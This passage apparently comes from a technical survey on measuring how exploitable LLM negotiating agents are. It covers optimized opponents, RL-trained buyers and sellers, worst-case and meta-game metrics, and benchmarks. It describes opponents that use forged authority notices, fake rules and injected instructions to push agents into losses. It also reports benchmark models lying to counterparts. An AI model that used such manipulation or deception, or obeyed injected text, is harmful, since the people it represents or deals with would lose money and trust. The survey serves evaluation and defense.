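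Wang and colleagues conclude that the opponents did not rely mainly on prompt injection, but this is hard to judge from their list of tactics, because four of the six groups in the dividing game and two of the six in the trade game involve a fake authority or a fake technical rule. The groups also show only which tactics survived the search, not how much profit each one brought in. The rules allowed forged notices, so the figures describe an agent on an open channel with no filter on the counterpart's text. A search barred from forgery might have found much less, or an equally profitable lie about the market.

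*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models as personal agents that bargain for a user, using fixed tactics instead of a search. Instructions injected into the counterpart's messages raised the breach rate, the rate at which agents failed to protect the user, by 16 percentage points. Claims of authority left it unchanged, and urgency raised it by a statistically insignificant 1 point. Yet both tactics appear in the prompts that Wang and colleagues' search selected. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but one plausible explanation is that a standard version of a tactic fails where a version tuned to the target succeeds. If so, an agent that passes a checklist of known tactics may still be easy to exploit.

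### What the repair restored

The next table shows the targets' average results in the dividing game before and after Wang and colleagues added the rules drawn from each target's worst losses. The first column, 40 minus the ordinary opponent's gain, is the most the target can have earned on average before anyone optimized against it.

| Target | Against the ordinary opponent, at most | Against the optimized opponent | Against the same optimized opponent after the repair |
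|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.50 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.00 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 18.50 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 18.00 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 18.75 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.75 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

After the repair, every target went from a loss to a profit. But a target that refused every offer would score zero, so 25 of the 32 points that GPT-OSS-120B gained could have come from refusing alone. Its average of 7.00 might mean an even split in seven episodes and no deal in the other 13, or a small profit in all 20. Wang and colleagues report neither the number of deals after the repair nor the opponent's earnings, so either is possible. They also don't report how the repaired targets did against the ordinary opponent, and rules written from the worst episodes could make an agent too suspicious of honest customers.

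The intervals in this table are correctly centred on the improvement, but they are too narrow. For GPT-5.2 the printed margin is 1.6, while the mix of 13 losses and 7 refusals before the repair would alone produce a margin of about 4.6. The improvements are large enough to hold with corrected intervals.

The table covers only the opponents that the rules were written to stop. Wang and colleagues give no figures for their preliminary tests against newly optimized opponents.

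In a somewhat harder test, *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained two small models to protect the interests of the people they represent, using Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the only opponent, and then tested them against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had never faced. More than 80% of the improvement carried over, so the models had learned more than Qwen's particular habits. An unfamiliar opponent is still an easier test than one optimized against the trained models.

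### Opponents trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike prompt tuning, reinforcement learning changes the opponent's underlying model, and it can use far more practice. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, to bargain with a frozen copy of the same model over 802 products listed on Amazon, and kept another 128 products for testing. Each product had its own cost and budget, so the buyer could not rely on a single price. Training took about 60 updates of 512 negotiations each, or roughly 31,000 in total.

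The buyer's reward for a deal was its share of the bargaining range:

$$R = \frac{\text{budget} - \text{price}}{\text{budget} - \text{cost}}$$

The buyer received a reward of zero if the talks failed and −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the format. If the cost was above the budget, so that no worthwhile deal existed, any purchase earned a negative reward.

The untrained buyer opened close to its budget. Within a dozen updates it learned to open very low, but from about the 12th to the 20th update sellers kept walking away and fewer deals closed. It then raised its opening offers a little and began closing deals again. In the last 30 updates its opening offers dropped again, but it still reached a deal about 90% of the time because it had become better at keeping the seller talking.

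One test item was a cologne that cost the seller 23.24, and the buyer had a budget of 56. The untrained buyer offered 50, received a counteroffer of 60 and went straight to 56, which left it with no surplus. The trained buyer started at 10, moved to 25 and then 30, and told the seller that it could go no higher. It bought the cologne for 30, which gave it 79% of the range between the seller's cost and its own budget and left the seller a profit of 6.76.

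The next table shows the average reward that the trained buyer and GPT-5.4, as a buyer with high reasoning effort, earned against different sellers. The first four sellers are the Qwen3 model that the trained buyer trained with, under different instructions.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary instructions | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-30B, told to beg for a higher price | 0.695 | 0.380 |
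| Qwen3-30B, told to insult and threaten | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-30B, told to refuse almost every offer | 0.117 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 0.408 | 0.182 |

The trained buyer did best against every seller, and nearly twice as well as GPT-5.4 against the ordinary seller. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer closed fewer deals, 75.0% compared with 91.4%, but took much more from each. It leads however the paper's figures are read, but the exact amount per deal is unclear because the paper gives 0.408 as both the average reward and the buyer's share in completed deals. The two can't be equal if a quarter of the talks failed. If the reward is right, the share per deal was about 0.54. If the share is right, the reward was about 0.31, and the corresponding figure for GPT-5.4 falls to about 0.17.

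The software that ran these negotiations intercepted any seller response that went below cost, so that the buyer would learn persuasion instead of exploiting the seller's arithmetic mistakes. This rule also removes the most profitable flaw in Wang and colleagues' trade game. Scaled to the 80/40 example, a reward of 0.766 is a gain of about 31, and the rule capped the possible gain at 40. Wang and colleagues' searched buyer gained 48.75 from Qwen3-32B, a similar model without that protection. Results with the cap are more relevant to a company whose sales software checks every price against a floor, and results without it are more relevant to a company that relies on the prompt alone.

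Other trained agents also tend to earn more while closing fewer deals. The 30-billion-parameter seller in *Learning to Sell* (2026), which bargains over several products at once, captured 42.5% of the available surplus and sold 64.7% of the items, while GPT-5.4 captured 31.5% and sold 78.1%. This pattern is not universal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent then recovered the lost deals but gave up part of the extra surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal.

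### Losses that no bargaining theory can excuse

A large gain for the opponent does not show whether it found a flaw in the target or bargained well. Selling an item that costs 40 for 20 is a mistake however the surplus should be split. In Wang and colleagues' trade game, five targets made this kind of mistake on average. In the dividing game all six did, though GPT-5.2's mistake appears only when its deals are separated from its refusals. An evaluator should therefore measure how often and by how much the target ends up worse off than its outside option, as well as whether the opponent's average gain passes the limit.

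The test can't show whether a model was manipulated when the price falls inside the range. GPT-5.2's average price of 43.25 in the trade game left it with 3.25 of the 40. A seller with no information about the buyer might reasonably accept that, but GPT-5.2 may also have been manipulated as badly as the others and stopped conceding slightly sooner.

Some games can't test whether an opponent can push a negotiator past the point where it should walk away. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), sellers negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms. A seller scores from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 if it fails to agree. Even the worst contract scores higher than no contract, so the seller never has a reason to walk away.

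### Comparing with a reference target

Within the bargaining range, an evaluator can run the same kind of search against a language model and a reference target whose policy is known, then compare the gains. For example, if a scripted seller with a cost of 40 accepts nothing below 60, a buyer who values the item at 80 can gain at most 20 from it. If a search gains 37 from a language model under the same conditions, the model has conceded 17 more than the script. This difference depends on the choice of script, since a seller that holds out for 79 would make almost any model look weak.

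The reference can also be another language model. In Wang and colleagues' trade game, GPT-OSS-120B conceded 23.5 more than the reference, GPT-5.2, and Kimi-K2 conceded 3.75 more. The comparison is fair because the search had the same budget against each model and GPT-5.2 played all the opponents. But it measures only relative weakness, and GPT-5.2 may itself be far from robust.

A scripted seller, such as one that names a fixed offer and waits, would show how much of a trained seller's score an unvarying strategy could earn. Tabacof and Joglekar acknowledge that they didn't include one. Their largest sellers learned to name contract terms in the first message. After training at the higher of two main learning rates, a 12-billion-parameter seller did so in 76.6% of negotiations, up from 2.4%, and a 31-billion-parameter seller in 99.7%, up from 26.0%. If the buyers had accepted these openings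 unchanged, the sellers would have scored about 0.75, and the final contracts were worth only about 0.13 less. A script with a greedy opening might therefore do nearly as well. But the 4.5-billion-parameter seller improved the most while naming terms in its first message in only 20.7% of negotiations, so the opening can't be the whole explanation.

In bargaining over several terms, one party can gain at the other's expense, as with a single price, but both can also gain if each gives way on terms it cares less about. At the lower learning rate, the buyer's losses made up about 90% of what the two largest sellers gained in the deals. At the higher rate, they made up about half, and the combined value of the contracts rose. Sellers trained at the higher rate were better at finding mutually beneficial trades as well as at taking a larger share.

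### How much belongs to the target?

Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, estimated how much each side affected the outcome. In each of 1,049 games, one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, while another tried to raise money from it for a cause. Fifteen agents played both roles against one another. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, and the requester's explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%. Refusing the first request was the best single sign of a robust holder.

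The 2% measures how little unadapted requesters differ from one another, so it doesn't show that outcomes depend almost entirely on the target. The requesters in this tournament had not adapted to anyone, and all worked from one of two prompts, which differed in whether the money was for one person or a group. An opponent that has searched for a weakness can matter far more. In Wang and colleagues' dividing game, a new prompt raised the same model's gain against the same target, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.50 to 65.00.

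Sadab and colleagues also trained a small model for each role. Against the untrained holder, the untrained requester took 90.6% of the money and the trained one took 99.0%. Against the trained holder, which had learned to refuse, the untrained requester got nothing and the trained one got 2.1%. A holder in that game loses nothing by always refusing, but a seller trained the same way might never make a sale.

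An agent that is good at persuading others can still be easy to persuade. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always did the persuading. When the model then played the role of holding the money, it gave away 83.5% of it, up from 12.4% before the further training. A company that trains an agent to sell should test whether the training has also made the agent easier to persuade as a buyer.

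In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller against three frozen copies of the 30-billion-parameter buyer, each with a different budget. The seller could send only seven messages in total, so it had to choose which buyers to send them to. In one test, a buyer that could pay up to 38.37 for an item costing 18.75 opened at 10.45. The seller kept asking for the list price of 34.99, and the buyer raised its offer to 18.00 and then to 32.50, where they closed. The buyer had conceded 70% of the range between the item's cost and its own maximum, although it had learned to bargain hard against a different seller.

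Much of the trained seller's advantage came from selling to the buyer with the largest budget, which it did in 99.5% of its deals, compared with 38.2% for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. Finding that buyer is good business and doesn't depend on any one buyer making a mistake. The rules also replaced any bid above a buyer's budget, so this seller, like the trained buyer, could not have learned to cause outright losses.

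### Trying the same opponent on other targets

If an opponent has learned a quirk of one model, its advantage should disappear against others. Tabacof and Joglekar report a clear case of this in a seller with 2.3 billion parameters, trained at ten times the normal learning rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Across two test buyers, it scored an average of 0.050 higher than the untrained model. It gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is also from OpenAI, but its change against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was −0.012, indistinguishable from zero.

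The seller's approach was crude. When talks failed, it had typically repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns, and it closed fewer deals than before training. Tabacof and Joglekar call this overoptimization against the pool of training buyers, since refusing to concede worked against OpenAI's models but not Anthropic's. They tested only one buyer from each company, so they can't tell whether the weakness belongs to a whole family of models or to one model. They also trained the seller only once. A version trained at three times the normal rate had a gap of 0.032 between the two buyers, compared with 0.175 for the version trained at ten times the normal rate, and scored about as well overall.

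The 30-billion-parameter buyer passed a similar test when it faced GPT-5.4, which had played no part in its training. Its reward fell from 0.766 to 0.408, but GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for all the buyers, and the trained buyer kept its lead. Liu, Chen and colleagues' test of their multi-buyer seller is weaker evidence of transfer. With five buyers, more varied budgets and free opening offers, the seller still scored 0.540, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.400. But the buyers came from three points in a single training run, so the test changed the market much more than it changed the opposing model.

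Wang and colleagues optimized a separate opponent for each target and report no results for playing one target's opponent against another target. That experiment would take little work because the prompts already exist. If the prompt tuned against GPT-OSS-120B also gained more than 40 from GLM-4.6, someone could reuse it against either model without doing any search.

An opponent that beats many models is not necessarily skilled, because the models may share the same flaw. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language-model negotiators worked out the other side's preferences accurately and early but seldom used them to get better terms. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. A buyer could therefore beat a whole panel of models just by opening with an extreme price. Adding a scripted seller to the panel, whose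 concessions follow a fixed schedule regardless of the buyer's first offer, would show how much of the buyer's success depends on its opening.

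## How does an agent fare across a range of opponents?

Most opponents that a negotiating agent meets will not have prepared for it over thousands of conversations. To measure how the agent does against them, an evaluator can choose a list of opponents in advance, run the agent against each one, and report its average and worst results. These results depend on which opponents are on the list, but not on how thorough a search for exploits was.

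### The average, the worst opponent and the worst tenth

Let $S$ be the list. The target's lowest average surplus on it is

$$W_S(\pi) = \min_{\sigma\in S} u_{\text{target}}(\pi,\sigma)$$

The list leaves out most possible opponents, so $W_S$ can be higher than the true worst case, $H$, but never lower.

Suppose 70% of a seller's customers are easygoing, 25% haggle hard and 5% lie about rival offers. The hypothetical numbers below show what two sellers earn from each type of customer.

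| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing buyers (70%) | 26 | 20 |
| Hard hagglers (25%) | 14 | 18 |
| Liars (5%) | 2 | 12 |
| Average over all buyers | 21.8 | 19.1 |
| Worst kind of buyer | 2 | 12 |
| Average over the worst tenth of buyers | 8 | 15 |

Seller A does better on average, but seller B does better in the worst case. The last row is a compromise that averages over the worst tenth of buyers, a measure known in financial risk management as expected shortfall. For seller A, that tenth consists of all the liars and an equal number of hagglers, so the average is (2 + 14)/2 = 8. A rare type of opponent still affects this figure but cannot determine it alone.

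The evaluator may not know the proportions. In that case the list can contain probability distributions over opponents, and the score is the lowest average under any of them:

$$W_D(\pi) = \min_{\mu\in D} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim\mu}\, u_{\text{target}}(\pi,\sigma)$$

If the company believes that liars could make up 5% to 20% of its customers, replacing easygoing ones, seller A's lowest average is 18.2 and seller B's is 17.9. Seller A stays ahead until liars reach about 22% of customers. The worst-tenth average is also a lowest average, taken over all distributions that give each kind of buyer at most ten times its usual share.

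A buyer who refuses every deal would give every seller the same minimum surplus of zero. The evaluator can leave that buyer out, or score each seller by how far it falls short of the best result that any tested seller got from the same buyer. If the evaluator averages the worst tenth of negotiations instead of the worst tenth of buyers, many of those negotiations will have low surpluses only because the seller's cost was close to the buyer's limit. The evaluator should therefore divide each surplus by the gap between the two.

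Noise pushes the agent's lowest average down, just as it inflates the score of the best of sixty prompts. If twenty opponents are equally hard, the lowest of the twenty measured averages will be about 1.9 standard errors below the true average, so the evaluator should run new negotiations with the opponent that appears hardest.

### Choosing an agent as a move in a game

When people send agents to negotiate for them, each side chooses its own agent. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in language, describes this choice as a *meta-game*. Each player's move is to pick one of the available language models, knowing which family of games the model will play but not the particular numbers.

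In 2025, Smithline and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied agents that negotiated how to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. The agents included nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple rule-based agents. The team estimated each agent's payoff against every other agent, found equilibria of the resulting meta-game, and measured each agent's regret at those equilibria.

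An invented example shows the steps. Three agents bargain in pairs over a surplus of 40, and the table gives each row agent's average earnings against each column agent.

| | Against Rigid | Against Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0 | 32 |
| Flexible | 8 | 20 |
| Eager | 6 | 16 |

If everyone used Flexible, anyone could gain by switching to Rigid. If everyone used Rigid, nobody would ever make a deal, and switching to Flexible would pay. The equilibrium is a population $x$ with 60% Rigid and 40% Flexible, where both earn 12.8. Against this population, an agent's regret is

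$$\text{regret}(i) = \max_j u(j,x) - u(i,x)$$

Eager earns 10 against the population, so its regret is 2.8. Rigid and Flexible have no regret.

Smithline and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the "lowest exploitability" of the agents they listed. In poker, exploitability measures how much an opponent could gain by adapting to a fixed target. Here it means regret in a meta-game, which is how much the target's user would gain by switching to another listed agent while the opponents stay the same. A low figure for o3-mini therefore means that its user could gain little by switching, but it does not limit how much an opponent tuned against o3-mini could take.

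The two OpenAI models also best balanced the parties' combined payoff with fairness, which the team measured by envy-freeness, meaning that neither side would prefer the other's share. Even a rigid strategy called Tough, which doesn't adapt to its opponent, exposed systematic weaknesses in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. A weak result against Tough can come from conceding too much or from refusing deals that were still worth having, and these need opposite fixes. The team also tried prompts with increasing amounts of strategic advice, and each increase reduced blatant mistakes. An entry on the list is therefore a model together with its prompt, and a weak entry may only need better instructions.

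The payoffs in such a table are estimates, and errors in them change both the equilibrium and the scores. Smithline and colleagues measured this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which usually means drawing a new sample of negotiations from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, recomputing everything from it, and doing this many times to see how much the results vary. In the invented example, suppose that two Rigid agents earned 4 each instead of 0. The equilibrium share of Rigid would rise from 60% to 75%, but Eager's regret would only fall from 2.8 to 2.5. A researcher can therefore be fairly sure about an agent's regret without being sure which agents people would choose.

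Using the equilibrium instead of a plain average over the list also keeps near-copies from distorting the ranking. Against one Rigid and one Flexible opponent, Rigid averages 16 and Flexible 14. If the evaluator adds two more copies of Rigid to the field, Rigid averages 8 and Flexible 11, so the order flips. The equilibrium doesn't change, because the copies only split Rigid's 60% share. This matters in practice because lists of language models often contain several versions from the same company. However, the method assumes that people choose agents well. If many people use Eager because it's cheap, the equilibrium won't match the mix of agents actually in use.

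### Counterparts with a known rule

When two language models bargain, a poor result could be due to either one. Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, by using the simulated counterpart described earlier, whose price moves follow known probabilities. Each agent goes through 1,800 negotiations of up to ten rounds, with the same hidden numbers and random draws for every agent.

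Each counterpart has a reservation price, a degree of urgency and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never accepts an offer beyond its reservation price. For other offers, the chance of acceptance rises with how good the offer is, how urgent the counterpart is and how near the deadline is. When it makes a counteroffer, it gives up a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance between its last price $p$ and its reservation price $r$:

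$$p_{\text{next}} = p - \lambda\,(p - r) + \text{noise}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a simulated seller with a limit of 40 and a last price of 70 would ask for about 64 and then about 59. Urgency raises $\lambda$ and an aggressive stance lowers it. It also tends to fall after the agent makes a large concession, so the counterpart then concedes more slowly.

The counterparts come in six families, and the agent isn't told which one it is facing. Candid and Taciturn counterparts change their prices mainly according to their hidden situation, while Expressive and Strategic ones respond more to what the agent has just done. Messages from Candid and Expressive counterparts hint at their real stance, while those from Taciturn and Strategic ones reveal little. Stochastic counterparts have noisy prices and give weak hints. Adversarial counterparts bargain hard, write pressuring messages and are more often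 aggressive. Each family has 100 ordinary negotiations, 100 in which the counterpart is unusually urgent and 100 in which no worthwhile deal exists. The agents play buyer and seller equally often.

The table gives results for five of the 13 language models and for a script that concedes 30% of its remaining room with every offer. The last column compares the agent with the reference policy that Zhang and colleagues calculated for this counterpart.

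| Agent | Share of the bargaining range captured | Deals reached when one was possible | Percentage of the reference policy's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 76.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.639 | 99.7% | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 66.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 56.6 |
| Script conceding 30% | 0.387 | 99.9% | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 22.2 |

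Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of the 13 and GPT-4o-mini the lowest, below the scripts. Doubao, a ByteDance model, closed almost every possible deal but captured a much smaller share than Claude, so a company that tracked only its agent's deal rate would miss the difference.

All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages contained useful hints. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the bargaining range for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. More information should not reduce earnings, since an agent could ignore the messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to warm messages that led the models to concede too much and pressure that made their play brittle. GPT-5.2 writes these messages with no stake in the outcome, and nobody chose the wording to harm a particular agent. If incidental friendliness reduces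 a strong model's earnings by 0.06 of the range, an opponent that searches for the right tone could probably get more.

The effect was weaker in a more realistic market. When the team reran 11 of the models with price histories for 831 Amazon products in place of abstract goods, the penalty shrank for all 11, by a median of 0.040. The known prices seem to have given the models a more reliable reference point than the counterpart's mood. The ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90), which is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one set of prices. Because the counterpart followed the same rule in both versions, the result doesn't show how the models would fare against other kinds of opponent.

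Because the rule is known, the team could also find out why agents fall short of the reference. They gave some agents an exact calculation of what a perfect reasoner would believe about the counterpart, and told others the counterpart's real type. The calculation closed only 1% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the reference, while knowing the type lifted Claude above it. GPT-4o-mini gained little from either, and 98% of its gap remained even when it knew the type, so its problem is using information rather than getting it. Claude could beat the reference because the team computed that policy on a simplified grid of prices, which makes it very good but not quite the best possible.

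The Adversarial family produced the lowest surplus for most agents. If each family is treated as one distribution, an agent's average against this family is close to the worst case over distributions defined above. But Zhang and colleagues chose the family's settings in advance and used the same ones for every agent, so the settings aren't tailored to any particular model's weaknesses. In the 600 negotiations where no worthwhile deal existed, 12 of the 13 models never reached an agreement, and Qwen3.6-Plus reached one. But the buyers that Wang and colleagues tuned pushed most of their targets below cost. Those targets were mostly earlier models under different rules, but the difference is a reason not to assume that an agent that avoids bad deals against fixed opponents will also avoid them against an adaptive one.

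Small shortfalls can also add up. In another test, each agent ran a business that carried its cash balance from one negotiation to the next and paid a fixed cost each period plus a charge for each round of talks. The five strongest models never went bankrupt and ended with $380 to $443. Grok 4.20, whose surplus in the main benchmark was only slightly below GPT-5.5's, went bankrupt in one of four sessions and ended with an average of $110. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Four sessions are too few to rank agents by survival, but the test accounts for the risk of bankruptcy, which average surplus leaves out. A bankrupt business can't recover its losses on the next deal.

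### Everyone against everyone

A tournament can be run without a simulator or an equilibrium. Bergemann and colleagues (whose training experiments are described earlier) also had five models negotiate in every pairing, as both buyer and seller, including against themselves. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in all, with formal offers kept separate from messages. The buyer's limit was above the seller's cost for 400 of the products, and no worthwhile deal existed for the other 200.

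The published results include the buyer's share of the surplus for every pairing, so readers can compare each model's worst case with its average. The table covers only completed deals, and each lowest figure is the model's average against its hardest opponent.

| Model | Average share as buyer | Lowest share as buyer | Average share as seller | Lowest share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 32.3% | 77.0% | 67.7% |
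| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 28.8% | 72.6% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 22.5% | 49.6% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 44.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 11.6% | 57.6% | 47.0% |

Ranking the buyers by average or by worst case gives the same order. For sellers, the two rankings differ only in that GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash are tied on average, but Flash kept more against the hardest buyer, which for both was OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Flash still kept more when failed talks are counted as zero, about 45.8% to GPT-4.1's 43.7%.

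The effect is much larger in the cases without a worthwhile deal. GPT-4.1 sold below its own cost in 2.3% of them. All 23 of those sales came in its 200 negotiations with o3, and none in its 800 negotiations with the other four buyers. Gemini-2.5-Flash sold at a loss to o3 19 times and Gemini-2.5-Pro 7 times, and neither did so with any other buyer. If Bergemann and colleagues had left o3 out of the tournament, three of the remaining four sellers would never have sold at a loss.

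o3 wasn't looking for weaknesses. It had the same instructions as every other model, and as a seller it opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded quickly enough to close 95.6% of the possible deals. As a buyer it conceded the least. Ordinary hard bargaining by one capable opponent was enough to expose a fault that 800 other negotiations had not.

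Dividing the results more finely gives even lower figures. Gemini-2.5-Flash, buying from o3, kept 11.6% of the surplus overall but only 6.0% on the cheapest fifth of the products, where the bargaining ranges were narrow. Each group has 80 negotiations, so some of the variation between groups is chance, and an evaluator who keeps subdividing will eventually find a group that looks alarming.

### Human counterparts

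Most agents will negotiate with people, at least sometimes. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. Students sold a property to a model in one exercise (89 completed sessions) and negotiated the terms of a job in another (55 completed sessions). They had just been taught specifically how to handle the job negotiation. GPT-5, which Zhu and colleagues treat as representative of the strongest agents, matched or outperformed the students.

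Results from a class exercise are useful evidence of how an agent does against capable people who take the exercise in good faith. They are weaker evidence about exploitability, because students have little chance to learn an agent's habits, whereas a professional buyer who deals with the same agent every week could learn them and share them with colleagues.

Humans also differ from models in ways that an average hides. In the bargaining games of *GLEE*, people did considerably worse than language models in one role and significantly better in the other, even though both roles had much the same information. Testing an agent only against models would miss whatever these people did better.

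Zhu and colleagues also ran a tournament among 13 models, with each pairing playing each role six times in every scenario. They gave each model one skill score. The expected difference between two models' shares depends on the gap between their scores, adjusted for who speaks first and which role each has. The ranking is stable, has proper confidence intervals, and doesn't depend on the order of the matches. But a single score can't show that a model does well in general and badly against one particular rival, as GPT-4.1 did against o3.

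The choice of entrants also affects the ranking. Zhu and colleagues started from 326 models and dropped those that failed checks, including a practice case in which the right decision was to walk away. That's sensible for a contest, but the 13 that remained are more disciplined than the models an agent might meet on an open market. They aren't more honest, however. Gemini-3-Pro lied in about 39.9% of the measured cases, GPT-5.2 in 33.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 31.7%, so a field of ordinary models already includes a good deal of deception, even if no one adds deceptive agents on purpose.

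### Who belongs on the list?

Every score in this section depends on the choice of opponents, so that choice needs a justification. The most direct one is that the opponents resemble the people the agent will meet. A company with records of past negotiations can estimate how many of its customers open low, walk away early or mention a competitor. Large public marketplaces can also provide data. For example, Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Backus and others of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which patient buyers got lower prices and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. A list of opponents could vary patience and experience in the proportions found there. However, customers may behave differently once they learn they are dealing with software, and the records come from before they knew.

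Another defense is to test against a wide range of opponents. TERMS-Bench varies one feature of the counterpart at a time, so readers can see which features hurt an agent and add more opponents that vary them. A few extreme scripted opponents, such as a buyer who never moves from its first price, are also easy to add and seem worthwhile, since Smithline and colleagues found so much with one rigid strategy.

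A list of opponents also goes out of date. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and found that more capable agents increased the combined payoff but also took more from weaker ones. The change from fair to exploitative play happened within the range of current leading models. An unchanged agent may therefore do worse against this year's opponents than it did against last year's. Extra reasoning time did not reliably improve bargaining, so giving an old opponent more of it is no substitute for testing against a newer one. Gaps in capability mattered less in treaty negotiations than in dividing items or a shared budget.

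Developers who train an agent against the list need to hold out some opponents for testing. Bergemann and colleagues trained a seller with 8 billion parameters using GPT-4.1 as its only opponent in the reinforcement-learning stage. Afterwards, in cases where no worthwhile deal existed, it sold to GPT-4.1 at a loss 4.0% of the time, the same rate as before any training. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained against, the rate rose from 4.0% to 6.5%. Testing only against GPT-4.1 would have missed this increase.

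The most demanding way to widen a list of opponents is to add ones built to beat the agents already on it. The evaluator searches for strong opponents against the target, adds the strongest one found, and repeats the search until it finds none stronger. A standard version of this loop in game research is *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which computes an equilibrium over the current list, trains a best response to it, adds the new strategy, and starts again. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) includes results from PSRO with language models. Others can reuse the opponent added in each round.

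Adding an exploiter can reduce an agent's lowest average without changing its regret. Suppose someone finds a Trickster that leaves Eager with 2 of the 40, but earns only 5 against Rigid and 10 against Flexible. Eager's lowest average drops from 6 to 2. Its regret remains 2.8, because the Trickster earns 7 on average against the equilibrium population, well below 12.8, so nobody who chose well would use it. For a company that sells through Eager, the lowest average is the score that matters, because an attacker who knows which agent the company uses doesn't need a strategy that works against everyone else.

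The minimum can only fall as the list grows, so comparing agents requires using the same list and the same amount of searching against each one. If a developer ran 50 searches against its own agent and none against a rival's, and added every exploiter it found to the list, its own agent would look worse mainly because the developer had been more careful. Running equal searches against both agents and then testing each one against all the exploiters removes this bias.

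## Does the agent give away its private limit, and what does that cost?

An opponent that knows a seller's reservation price can offer slightly more and refuse to go higher, so it has little need to search for weaknesses. Evaluators therefore often check whether a negotiating agent keeps its limit private. They do this in three ways, which can give different answers.

In a *disclosure test*, the evaluator checks whether the agent's messages state the limit or hint at it. In an *inference test*, the evaluator trains an observer to predict the limit from the transcript and compares its predictions with the best guess from the *prior*, which is what anyone would believe about the limit before the talks. In a *price test*, the evaluator tells an opponent the limit and measures how much more that opponent earns than one that was not told.

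Suppose a seller never mentions its cost but always opens at 1.5 times that cost. It passes a disclosure test but fails an inference test completely, because an observer who has seen a few of its past sales can divide any opening price by 1.5 to find the cost. If the seller also rejects every offer below 60, and its cost is always below 60, a buyer who knows this policy offers 60 whether or not it knows the cost. The price test would then show that the leak loses the seller no money.

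### What the limit is worth

Suppose a buyer values an item at 80, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80. The buyer makes one offer, and the seller accepts if it covers the cost. An offer of $p$ succeeds with probability $(p-20)/60$ and earns $80-p$ when it does, so the buyer's average gain is

$$\frac{(80-p)(p-20)}{60}$$

The buyer's best offer is 50. Half of all sellers accept it and the buyer gains 30 from each, so the buyer averages 15. The sellers who accept have costs between 20 and 50 and gain 15 on average, or 7.5 averaged over all sellers.

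A buyer who knows the seller's cost offers exactly that amount, always gets a deal and keeps the whole difference. The buyer averages 30 and the seller gets nothing. The leak earns the buyer an extra 15 but costs the seller only 7.5, because the other 7.5 comes from deals that would otherwise have failed. An evaluator who reports only the buyer's extra earnings would therefore overstate the seller's loss by a factor of two.

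A smaller leak can help the seller. Suppose the buyer learns only whether the seller's cost is above or below 50. If it is below, the buyer still offers 50. If it is above, the buyer offers 65, and half of the sellers with costs above 50 accept.

| What the buyer knows about the cost | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it lies between 20 and 80 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
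| Whether it is above or below 50 | 18.75 | 9.38 | 28.13 |
| The exact figure | 30 | 0 | 30 |

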